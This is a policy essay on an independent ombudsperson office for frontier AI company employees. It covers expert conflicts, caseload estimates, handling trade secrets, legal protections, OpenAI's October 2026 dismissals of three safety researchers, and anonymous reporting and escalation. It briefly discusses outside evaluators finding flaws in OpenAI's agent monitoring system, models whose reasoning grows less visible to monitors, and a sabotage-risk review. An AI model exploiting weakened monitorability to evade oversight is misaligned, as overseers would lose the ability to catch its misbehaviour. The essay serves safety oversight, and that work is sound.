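Using self-reported figures, Ganz and Koch put the median total pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. That implies cash pay of roughly $240,000 to $310,000, which a well-funded office could match. It couldn't match the equity, let alone the pay of the most sought-after people. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, an opinion piece, values good AI researchers at tens of millions of dollars each and calls them nearly irreplaceable.

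The office needs only a few people who can judge the claims. A good practitioner can check an access permission or repeat a test, so the office doesn't need famous scientists. It should offer cash pay near the industry's level and fixed terms of two or three years, so that people who join give up a few years' equity but not their careers. A government host would probably need an exemption from its ordinary pay scales.

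### Equity holdings

A former employee may still own a large stake in the company she is asked to judge. Daniel Kokotajlo's stake in OpenAI was worth about $1.7 million when he left. If the office's finding delayed a launch, an expert with that much equity could lose money, while one who owned shares in a competitor could gain.

Permanent staff should hold no equity in any frontier AI company, because a ruling on one affects them all. Disclosure alone wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, and neither would a blind trust, in which a trustee manages investments without telling the owner what they are. The owner would still know what was in the trust until the trustee could sell, and owners can usually sell shares in a private company only when it allows them to. The office could give new recruits until the next permitted sale to get rid of their shares and keep them off frontier cases until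 then. It can be more lenient with panel members, as long as it never gives them a case about a company they own shares in or one of its direct competitors.

An expert's former employer could also use her shares as leverage. Before she takes a case, the company should confirm in writing that it won't cancel her equity or exclude her from a share sale because of her work.

### Friendships in a small field

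Mowshowitz quotes another observer who considered the three fired researchers central to a petition for slower AI development, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack and an effort to get companies to agree on a monitoring standard. When so few people do so much of the work, an expert judging a claim may well have written a paper with the reporter or shared a house with the manager who ignored the reporter. The expert might even recognize an anonymous reporter from how they describe a test.

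The office should have every expert list her close contacts once a year, including recent co-authors, former managers, partners, housemates and funders. It could then rule out experts with conflicts of interest without telling them anything about the case. Asking them directly whether they know anyone involved would give the case away. The reporter should also be able to refuse an expert, as in AIWI's service.

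Employers create similar ties. In the October statement that Financial Express reproduced, OpenAI said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. The office might want some of the same people on its panel, but someone whose employer has such a contract, or hopes for one, shouldn't judge a claim about OpenAI.

These rules will sometimes exclude nearly everyone who understands the subject. In that case the office could use two experts with opposite ties, have each write an opinion before they talk to each other, and publish nothing that relies on only one expert's opinion. It could also assign a third person to challenge their conclusion. Durbin told the hearing about an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, whose job was to prove that a company's quantum computing project didn't work.

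### Knowledge that goes out of date

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela led OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks until the spring of 2025, when he became an intern on one of its healthcare teams. He said he had moved into management in 2009, become increasingly disconnected from hands-on work, and not contributed code for 11 years. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* also reports that OpenAI's internal safety group now changes its leadership every year to balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

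A manager may not need to write code, but someone who reads agent logs for the office needs recent practice. An expert who left a company two years ago may assume that its monitor still works the way it did then. The office could stagger its experts' terms so that about a third leave each year, and give each expert a month a year to work on current models at a university or nonprofit. Yearly turnover like OpenAI's would be too fast, since some experts would leave in the middle of a case.

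Before relying on someone's memory of a system, the office should ask when that person last used it and check the important details against current records.

### How many experts

There is no public count of frontier company staff, but Jasmine Wang, another of the fired researchers, guessed that the 1,386 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the petition for slower development, made up 8 to 10 percent of frontier company employees. That implies a total of 13,900 to 17,300. Koch's earlier estimate of a few thousand covered only a core group of insiders, whereas Wang's presumably includes everyone from salespeople to lawyers.

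If the office gets one or two reports a year for every 100 employees, it would receive about 140 to 350 reports a year. If each report takes 20 hours of an expert's time and an expert works 1,800 hours a year, the office would need two to four full-time experts. Both the reporting rate and the 20 hours are assumptions.

Better-founded reporting rates exist, but they differ widely. NAVEX, which sells reporting software, analysed 4,052 organizations for its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* and found a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. This is probably too high for companies in general, because NAVEX left out organizations with fewer than ten reports. ASIC's survey included companies with no reports, which made up 22 percent of its sample, and its median was only 0.22. ASIC warns against comparing the two directly.

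The NAVEX and ASIC data consist largely of workplace disputes. Product quality and safety accounted for 0.69 percent of the reports NAVEX analysed, which would come to about two a year across the frontier companies. ASIC found that 39 percent of disclosures qualified for whistleblower protection, which would come to 12 to 15 a year at its median rate. The nuclear regulator's caseload is probably the closest comparison. The median reactor site had three allegations in 2024, or 0.3 to 0.38 per 100 workers if a site has 800 to 1,000 workers.

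| Basis for the reporting rate | Reports per 100 staff | Reports a year | Full-time experts at 20 hours each | Full-time experts at 100 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 1–2 | 140–350 | 2–4 | 8–19 |
| Median client of a reporting-software company | 1.65 | 230–290 | About 3 | 13–16 |
| Median US reactor site, reports to the regulator | 0.3–0.38 | 40–65 | Fewer than 1 | 2–4 |
| Median Australian company surveyed | 0.22 | 30–38 | Fewer than 1 | About 2 |

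The number of hours each case takes matters as much as the reporting rate, but the evidence on it is worse. NAVEX's median case took 28 days to close and ASIC's average investigation took 49 days, but neither figure shows how many hours anyone worked. A serious case could easily take 100 hours. METR and Redwood spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack. Three investigators working eight-hour days would have worked 144 hours in that time, not counting the time needed to write their report.

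Most reports would need far less. If the office received 250 a year, an expert might need only three hours each to find that 200 of them raised no hard technical question. If the other 50 took 100 hours each, the total would be 5,600 hours a year, the work of about three full-time experts.

The range of expertise also requires roughly three people at minimum, because even an office with few cases needs a specialist in each of model testing, security and monitoring. Each would need a deputy on the panel for cases she can't take. At $300,000 each, the three specialists would cost $900,000 a year before overheads. A single inquiry that used as much computing as the Hugging Face one would add $400,000.

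## Deciding what employees may tell the office

The office couldn't check most claims without hearing company secrets. A specialist needs a hacking test's settings to repeat it, and a security engineer can't confirm a flaw without knowing which system has it. But collecting secrets from several competing companies would make the office a target for theft, and a single leaked file could cause the harm an employee had come to warn about. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions a recent arrest over the alleged bugging of sensitive discussions in an OpenAI meeting room, and a small office would probably be an easier target than OpenAI.

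Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the company can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The office should treat the two differently, because a company can agree in advance to risk losing money if a training method leaks, but the people harmed by leaked instructions for making a pathogen would be outsiders who never agreed to the risk.

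### What the office needs to see

The office can hear a description of a secret, send someone to look at it under the company's supervision, or hold a copy. It should choose the option that reveals the least while still letting it settle the question. An employee who only wants advice can usually leave secrets out, as Third Opinion asks employees to do.

| Material | What the employee may say at first | What the office needs to check it | What the office keeps |
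|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as test records and launch plans | A description | The disputed records; for model designs, only supervised sight | Those records until the case closes, then its findings |
| Model weights | That people could copy them, and how | Tests on the company's own computers, never a copy | Its findings |
| Security holes | Which system is affected and what an intruder could reach | Supervised sight | A description until the company repairs the hole, then a short summary |
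| Biological or chemical test results | The type of test, the score and why the score worries her | Supervised sight by one specialist | The specialist's conclusion |
| Classified material | Only that her concern involves it | Nothing; the office directs her to an authorized official | Nothing |
| Export-controlled material | A general description, after talking to a lawyer | Supervised sight by people whom the export rules allow | Its findings, once a lawyer has checked them |

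Most of the office's cases will involve trade secrets, which are roughly anything valuable that competitors don't know and the company takes care to protect. A disappointing test result can be a trade secret. If a tester says that her company rushed a test, her description gives only one side of a dispute, so the office will usually need the records. It will rarely need all of them. For example, to find out whether the test counted refusals as failures, it could ask for the scoring rules and a few hundred transcripts, with customers' names and training details removed.

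The most difficult trade secret to handle is a model's architecture, its internal design. Anthropic has given six METR employees roughly the access its own risk assessors have, except that they can't see architecture, customer data or legally privileged documents, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Architecture can matter a great deal for safety, since some designs make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Once a model exists, the office can often assess this risk without learning the architecture, by measuring how much bad behaviour a monitor catches. If a researcher objects to a design that hasn't been built yet, one expert would have to read the plans at the company. The office should negotiate this exception before it has a case, because companies will probably resist it more than any other.

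The office never needs a copy of a model's weights. An employee who brings one to prove that she could take it has caused a security breach herself, so the office should refuse the file and find her a lawyer.

When an employee reports a security hole, a working attack is the detail that would most help a thief, and the office can most easily do without it at first. The engineer who checks the claim can test the hole on the company's network and leave the details there. Once the company has fixed the hole, the office only needs to keep a record of how long it was open and whom the employee had told about it.

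Suppose a biologist says that her company scored a model as safe even though the model had supplied a laboratory step that the graders considered a serious obstacle for amateurs. The office needs to know how many questions the team asked, who graded the answers and what score would have triggered stronger safeguards, but it doesn't need the step itself in its files. A biosecurity specialist can read the transcripts at the company and report whether the graders were right. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, already reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, though it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An ombudsperson could agree to get the company's approval before publishing hazardous details, as long as she could still give its directors her full conclusion.

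Classified material belongs to the government, so no company can authorize its release to a private office. Some AI companies do military or intelligence work, and their cleared staff may bring concerns about it. The office should stop them before they describe anything and direct them to the inspector general of the agency concerned or to a lawyer with a security clearance.

Export controls are easier to break by accident. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in San Francisco. The office would have to know its experts' citizenship and immigration status, and a branch in London might be unable to help with an American case. The material's status under these rules can also change quickly, as it did for two Anthropic models in June. The office should have its own lawyer check the current rules, because asking the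 company could reveal that somebody had complained.

### Supervised sight

OpenAI tried a strict form of supervision between July 21 and August 11, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, someone accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose that it had done so.

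Later agreements give evaluators more freedom. METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they cover. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to withhold confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI may also ask Transluce to redact its report, but Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. An ombudsperson should insist on all of these terms.

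She could also borrow a test from METR (2026), which examined the redactions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. METR considered the general scope of the redactions, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, and whether Anthropic had balanced its own interests reasonably against the public's. It also asked whether any redaction was material to METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic made five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property, and METR thought those four were labelled appropriately. Materiality would be the most useful question in a case, because an ombudsperson can accept many redactions as long as none covers the disputed fact.

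Supervising an ombudsperson's access to records can expose the employee who contacted her, a problem that scientific evaluators mostly don't have. Her escort can see which log she opens, and the company's laptop can record every search. If only four people knew about that log, the company may be able to work out who told her about it. She should therefore ask for a broad set of records, such as all the safety tests from one month, and look through several before she opens the one she came for. The escort should come from a security team that doesn't report to the managers under suspicion, and the company should promise not to use the laptop's records to look for the employee.

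A company could alter a file after the ombudsperson's visit. To detect this, she can calculate a cryptographic fingerprint for each file she relies on, a short code that changes if the file does. She takes the codes with her, and the company promises to preserve the files. If the case later reaches the board, the directors can use the codes to check that they are reading what she read.

### Whom the law lets an employee tell

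The main American protection for people who disclose trade secrets is section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Exceptions to prohibitions*. It frees a person from criminal and civil liability under trade-secret law if she discloses the secret in confidence to an attorney or to a federal, state or local official, and does so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law."

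A private ombudsperson is not an official. But the section covers telling an official "either directly or indirectly", so an employee might argue that she had told the state attorney general through the office. She would risk a judge rejecting that argument, which would be weak if the office looked into her concern without forwarding anything to the attorney general.

The word "attorney" is more promising, because the clause on confidential disclosures doesn't say that the attorney must represent the employee. The office could therefore have a lawyer take the first call. But the lawyer might not be able to pass the secret to the office's testing specialist, whom the section doesn't mention. Having a lawyer take the call also wouldn't help if the danger breaks no law. Even where the immunity applies, it covers only liability under trade-secret law. It doesn't bar the company from dismissing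 her, and the company might still try to sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

California's SB 53 protects employees who report some dangers that break no other law, but only when they report to certain recipients. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists these as the state attorney general, federal authorities and internal compliance officers, so a private ombudsperson's office isn't included. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the act also bars contracts that would block the disclosures it protects. A contract that forbids staff to confide in a private ombudsperson wouldn't obviously fall under that ban. Senator Grassley's pending federal bill leaves the same gap.

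There may be a way around this in California. SB 53 requires companies to have a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). A company could appoint the outside office to run that process, much as Anthropic uses a reporting tool from NAVEX. An employee could then argue that a report to the office counts as internal. No court is known to have ruled on this, so the company should state in the appointment that it will treat such reports as internal.

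*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a post by Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organizations and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. His caution makes sense for outside groups in general, because anyone can found one and a competitor could fund it. It is less persuasive for a single office whose staff have been vetted by the companies and whose handling of secrets is inspected. Lawmakers could protect reports to that office without protecting reports to every self-described ombudsperson.

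### What a waiver or a statute would have to add

A company that wants its staff to use a private office can solve much of the problem itself, because an employee who shares a secret with the owner's permission isn't stealing it. Employers already have to mention the trade-secret immunity in contracts that cover confidential information, so they have an obvious place to put the permission. It would need at least these terms:

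- Current and former employees and contractors may tell the office about any serious risk, whether or not anyone has broken a law.
- The permission covers the office's lawyers and outside experts, and overrides earlier confidentiality agreements.
- The company won't punish someone who follows the office's rules but honestly misjudges how sensitive a detail is.
- The company won't search phones or accounts for messages to the office, or demand the office's records in a lawsuit against the reporter.
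- The employee can enforce these promises herself, and the company can't withdraw them for anything she has already disclosed.

A waiver still can't release other people's secrets. An engineer may know a chip supplier's plans or have read a customer's conversations, and her employer may have promised to protect both. A waiver also can't stop a prosecutor or another litigant from asking a court for the office's files, so the office's best protection is to keep little in them.

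A statute could fill most of these gaps. It would need to name the office, or specify who certifies one, and add it to the recipients in section 1833(b). It should cover serious dangers as well as violations, give a dismissed employee a remedy, and keep the office's records out of most lawsuits. Companies would reasonably want safeguards in return, such as criminal penalties for office staff who leak or sell what they learn.

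### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute over what staff may share outside the company. The fullest public account is a Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Over the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies not to make this change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.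 He also says OpenAI authorized him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Greenblatt soon had a second reason to talk to OpenAI's staff, because METR hired him as a contractor to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, and says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

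On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They saw that some of the researchers had set their messages with him to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

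OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In its October 9 statement, reproduced by Financial Express, the company said it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in an open letter. It also said it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

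All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. According to the Associated Press, they wrote in their letter that Balesni's contacts were part of his cross-company work on monitoring and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They also wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, Engadget reported. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. The Indian Express quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job." He defends disappearing messages as ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley.

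Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for her work and had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove it. She also says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so outsiders cannot tell what it did object to.

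Almost none of the important facts have been proven publicly. OpenAI hasn't published evidence that any of the three leaked a secret, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Reports also differ on what the secret was. The Journal describes the internal designs of models, while Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The motive is also unclear. The three were prominent internal critics, and at least two had been in close contact with the outsider whom OpenAI suspected, so the timing is consistent with either their criticism or the suspected leak as the motive.

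In a similar dispute in 2024, Mowshowitz recounts, OpenAI accused Leopold Aschenbrenner of leaking because he had shared a document with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner called the document harmless brainstorming.

None of the three researchers fired in October appears to have sued by late November. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter, including that it keep its promise to bring in outside assessors. When it announced the assessors' terms on November 16, all three researchers criticized the terms as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to after such a promise. METR has since hired Greenblatt.

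### Drawing the line beforehand

In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, "so that no one has to guess". An ombudsperson's office needs such rules whether or not the three leaked secrets, because clear rules would have made a real leak easier to prove and a false accusation harder to sustain.

Balesni's account shows how specific the rules have to be. He says he had permission to discuss a proposal with a named person, but that kind of permission doesn't settle which details he may include or which app he may use. The office and the company should agree on a written list of what employees may disclose and to whom. Someone at the office should be available to answer borderline questions before an employee discloses anything. Employees shouldn't have to ask the company, because the question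 could identify them.

The office and the company also have to agree on how employees will contact the office. Disappearing messages protect an employee if someone later seizes her phone, but a company looking for a leak may think she used them to hide something. The office should provide its own messaging system, publish how long it keeps messages, and have the company accept both in writing. Nobody could then treat automatic deletion as evidence against the sender. For documents, the office can keep a dated receipt with a digital fingerprint of each file and give the employee a copy. If the company later accuses her of disclosing something else, she can show what she gave the office, though the receipt can't prove that she gave nothing to anyone else.

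A company must still be able to act against a real leak. If it suspects that an employee who has used the office leaked information, it can suspend her access to sensitive systems while keeping her on full pay. Before dismissing her, it should tell her in writing what information it believes she disclosed, to whom and when, and let an investigator accepted by both sides examine the evidence on its premises.

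## Taking a concern from first contact to an answer

Once the office and a company agree on what employees may disclose, the office has to get an answer to a concern while that answer can still make a difference. The following case is invented.

An engineer at a frontier AI company learns that a team tested a five-week-old version of the company's next model to see whether it could help with cyberattacks. The company has trained the model further since then and plans to release it in ten days. Twelve people know which version the team tested. Three of them, including the engineer, objected in a meeting, and a manager told them the two versions were practically the same.

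OpenAI has faced a similar complaint. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, drawing on a Financial Times report, says a former technical employee called it bad practice to run safety tests on "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model still in development. OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The Financial Times also cited eight people who said testers had recently had only days for their evaluations, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers this rushed may not have time to repeat a test on the final version.

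### Ten days against three months

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, in the consolidated text from the European Union (2024), gives an authority seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. If the engineer wrote on Monday, the acknowledgement could arrive three days before the release and the feedback about twelve weeks after it. The EU AI Office's tool has deadlines in working days. According to Pingen, receipt is confirmed within seven working days, which would be the day before the release. The engineer would learn whether the office can handle the case within fourteen, which would be eight days after the release.

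An authority can act before these deadlines. Countries may also let their authorities handle serious breaches first when many reports arrive. But the rules don't tie any deadline to the date on which harm could begin.

A faster track has to set its deadlines by counting back from the release. Suppose repeating the test takes three days and the directors need a day to consider the result. The testers must then start on Sunday, so someone must order the test by Saturday. If the company gets a day to answer the office's question, and the directors get a day to act on a bad answer, the office must send its question on Thursday, which leaves it three of the ten days.

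The office could generally allow itself 30 percent of the time remaining. With two days left, that would be about 14 hours. A three-day test would no longer fit, so the office could only ask for a postponement.

| Step | Ordinary case | The ten-day case | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Any time | Monday | Staff ask for a name before explaining the risks of giving one |
| Acknowledgement | Within 7 days | Monday, within hours | The receipt gives no date for the next reply |
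| Sorting by urgency | Within 7 days | Monday evening | Almost every case counts as urgent, or none does |
| Checking | Within 30 days | By Thursday | Staff keep asking the reporter for documents they could get elsewhere |
| Question to the company | Answer due in 14 days | Thursday, answer due Friday | The company asks who complained, or answers a different question |
| Escalation | When an answer is late or inadequate | Directors on Friday, a regulator on Monday | Each recipient assumes that another is handling it |
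| Answer to the reporter | Within 3 months, with monthly updates | Wednesday | The letter says the company "addressed" the concern but not how |
| Closure and published record | After the office checks the fix | After the company's next release | Cases close on a promise |

### Making first contact anonymous

The 2024 letter asked for a "verifiably anonymous" process. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders gives an example of a process that would fail, in which a company sets up a telephone line to a single director who can tell which employee is calling and can keep embarrassing concerns quiet.

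The office could instead give the engineer a secret code that opens an anonymous two-way mailbox, like the ones the European Commission's tool and Third Opinion already use. Third Opinion runs on an open-source program called GlobaLeaks, so the office wouldn't have to write its own software.

The connection could still give the engineer away. *A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* (2013) points out that just visiting a whistleblowing website may raise suspicion. It proposes AdLeaks, an advertising network whose ads make visitors' browsers send back an encrypted zero, which an observer can't tell apart from a real message. The ombudsperson's office could similarly give employees an app that sends an encrypted message of the same size every day, even though nearly all of the messages would be empty. AdLeaks protects people from someone who only watches the network.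 It would not help against monitoring software on a company laptop, so the engineer should use her own device away from work.

The office has to decide whether to ask for proof that the person raising a concern works at the company. Without proof, a competitor could start an inquiry shortly before a rival's release. But an ordinary check, such as a message to the person's work email, would identify them. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could avoid this problem. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) describes using these proofs to show that someone belongs to a group without revealing who they are.

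At an AI company, it could work like this:

1. Each employee's device creates a secret number and sends the company a sealed form of it, called a commitment.
2. The company publishes one list of all these commitments. It must be the same list for everyone, because a list made for one employee would identify her.
3. The engineer sends the office a proof that she knows the secret number behind one of the commitments, without showing which.

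The proof shows only that the employee is someone on the list, so a list of 3,000 employees protects her far better than a list of twelve testers. It confirms that she works at the company but doesn't show whether she is telling the truth. Until companies issue the credentials needed for this proof, the office could accept a detail that only an insider would know, though that detail may also help identify her.

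The engineer still needs a reason to believe that the mailbox works as promised. If the office publishes its code, outsiders can check that the program doesn't store network addresses. This doesn't prove that the office's server is running the published code, so an outside auditor should inspect the server without notice and publish the findings. An employee who can't read code has to trust the auditor, but she doesn't have to trust her employer.

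### Twelve people, three objectors

None of this software prevents the content of the engineer's report from identifying her. If the company knows only that the report came from someone who knew about the test, a manager guessing at random has a one-in-twelve chance of naming her. If the report repeats the objection from the meeting, the candidates narrow to three and the chance rises to one in three. If one of those three was on leave and out of contact that week, the chance is one in two.

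The European Union's directive requires confidentiality for any information from which someone could work out the reporter's identity, directly or indirectly. Under that rule, the office should leave the objection out of anything it sends the company. On first contact, it should ask her how many people know the fact and how many have complained about it, then tell her plainly how easily the company could identify her.

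An inquiry can expose the employee who raised the concern even if the office's letter reveals nothing about her. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, study a case in which the company never sees a report but sees whom an auditor investigates. They propose making the auditor's choice partly random, so that the company can't be sure whether a report or chance led to an audit. They measure the protection with a number, δ. Whatever rule the company uses to infer from the audits that someone filed a particular report, its rate of correct detections can exceed its rate of false alarms by at most δ.

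Suppose δ is 0.1 and the company initially sees a 50 percent chance that a particular person filed the report. Watching the audits can then raise its chance of guessing correctly to at most 55 percent. The protection weakens if one person files several reports, and with three the limit rises to 65 percent.

This protection makes audits less likely to target the company with the most reports. The simplest method is to follow the reports some of the time and pick a company at random the rest. Richter and Kusner prove that this cannot beat pure chance by more than δ. With five companies, pure chance misses the one with the most reports 80 percent of the time, and the simple method would still miss it at least 70 percent of the time. Their own method adds random noise to each company's report count and audits the company with the highest result. It did much better in their simulations, because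 a large gap between companies' counts outweighs the noise.

An AI office with ten serious cases a year would rarely see a large gap between companies in the number of reports. If an office makes one choice a month for a year, with δ at 0.1, and has one report about one company and none about another, it would pick the wrong company about 45 percent of the time in the first month by Richter and Kusner's formula, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The office also can't rely on a random choice when a release is ten days away. Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits, and they warn that access logs or a very narrow audit could still expose someone.

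A small office would do better to ask every company the same questions before every release. For example, it could ask for the digital fingerprints of the version the company tested and the version it will release. Because the office sends this request whether or not anyone has complained, the request reveals nothing about the engineer. If the fingerprints differ, the office can ask why without relying on her report. The companies would have to agree to the extra paperwork, but a fingerprint takes little work to produce and contains no trade secrets.

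### Acknowledging and sorting the report

The office should normally acknowledge every report, but a reply can expose the reporter. The directive lets an authority stay silent if the reporter asks it to, or if a reply would endanger her anonymity. The office can leave the acknowledgement in a mailbox that only she will check. The acknowledgement should include a summary of her concern that she can correct, much as the directive lets people correct the minutes of a spoken report.

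Sorting is harder because the most serious concerns are not always the most urgent. A better test than severity or date alone is whether serious harm could become hard to reverse before the ordinary track ends. For example, a company can't recall a model once it has published the weights, though it can withdraw one that runs on its own computers. If the office ranks cases only by severity, the engineer's could wait behind a worse danger that is a year away. Ranking them only by date would tie the office's priorities to companies' release schedules and put a minor complaint about tomorrow's release first.

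One technically trained person on duty should be able to declare a case urgent, but removing that label should require two people. A false alarm takes up a few days of an expert's time, whereas missing an urgent case may let a release go ahead unexamined.

### Checking the claim

The office can quickly establish that the team tested an earlier version. It is harder to tell whether that matters, because even compressing a model for release changes its fingerprint, though it may barely affect what the model can do. The office's testing specialist would want to know what the five weeks of training involved. More training on programming could easily make a model better at cyberattacks, whereas training it to write more politely probably wouldn't.

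In an urgent case, the specialist should take a reasonable doubt to the company as soon as she can name a test that would settle it, rather than wait until she is sure. Here, she would need part of the cyberattack test repeated on the version due for release, which the company can do sooner than the office can. Going early does put the office's reputation at risk, since a few false alarms would make managers slower to answer.

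### Putting it to the company

The nuclear regulator's limits on sending a concern back to the accused company apply here, so the office should not send its question to the manager who dismissed the objection. The office also has to decide how much to disclose to the company. A full account of the allegation makes evasion difficult but may identify the engineer, while a neutral question protects her but lets the company answer narrowly.

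The office could ask which version the team tested, which version the company will release, and what evidence shows that the test results apply to the release version. The last question matters most because the company can't answer it by repeating that the versions are similar. In the invented case, the company's senior safety officer replies on Friday that the difference is "not material" and attaches no data.

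### Going over the company's head

Charnock and colleagues set out three escalation steps for outside assessors that an ombudsperson could use with few changes. The first is to go to a senior employee responsible for safety, who must review the findings and oversee the company's response. The second is to go to an independent oversight body, such as the board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the third is to go to a government body.

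| Recipient | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Senior safety officer | Knows the systems and can order a fix at once | May play down the problem, or lack the power to delay a release |
| Board or other oversight body | Can overrule managers | Depends on how independent it is and whether it can compel action |
| Government body | May have legal powers the company can't ignore | Raises the company's legal risk, so fewer companies may agree to take part |

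Charnock and colleagues deliberately leave open what should trigger each escalation. An ombudsperson could escalate when a deadline passes, when a reply doesn't answer the question, or when the recipient made the disputed decision. The safety officer's reply doesn't answer the question, so the ombudsperson writes to the directors on Friday evening. She asks them, by the end of Saturday, to order the repeat test or postpone the release. If they do neither, she notifies a regulator on Monday.

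Saunders prefers to skip step-by-step escalation. In his example of a good process, an anonymous concern goes simultaneously to every board member, any relevant regulator, and a technical expert at a government body without regulatory power. Nobody can then bury the concern, and no time is lost between steps. But more people see details that might identify the engineer, and the company gets no chance to fix a simple mistake first. Anthropic fixed a monitoring fault within a day of METR finding it, which suggests that this chance can be worth giving. Step-by-step escalation seems better for most concerns, but simultaneous notice is better when the release is less than about three days away or the complaint is about the senior safety officer and the directors.

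As the last step, Charnock and colleagues suggest sending a largely unredacted report to a government body. The agreement with the company should specify in advance which body receives the report, what would justify sending it, and what the office must still leave out. Without those terms, the ombudsperson could lose time arguing with lawyers about whether she may report to anyone at all.

### Championing a concern without a veto

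Suppose the directors read the ombudsperson's letter and decide to release the model on Thursday anyway. She can't stop them, but she can make it harder for them to do so without thinking or without anyone knowing.

An employee who raises a concern should have a right to a reasoned reply that states who made the decision, what evidence they saw and why they accept the risk. Someone has to sign the reply, and a director who would let "not material" pass in a meeting may hesitate to sign a statement to that effect when no data supports it. The ombudsperson's office should treat a missing or empty reply as a finding in itself.

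Access to the board should include a chance to speak to the directors without executives in the room, since executives could give them a misleading summary of a letter. Notifying a regulator creates a dated record that the directors knew of the concern, which would matter if someone later used the model in an attack, but it probably won't produce an order within days.

Publication is the strongest of these tools and the easiest to misuse. Saunders wants an independent body with enough credibility to say, without giving details, that it has received several confidential concerns and thinks a company is behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue. Such a statement would alert customers and journalists, but if it came out the week after the meeting, it could also help the company identify the three objectors. So while the company could still trace a statement to the engineer, the office should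 need her consent to publish anything about her case.

The engineer may also want to go public herself. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* left open how to decide when other processes have failed, and a deadline can partly settle this. Saunders imagines a company policy that allows 30 days for a response, after which an employee who has heard nothing talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as possible. For the engineer, 30 days would end almost three weeks after the release, so she should use the deadline the office gave the directors. If they don't reply properly by then, the office should certify that in writing.

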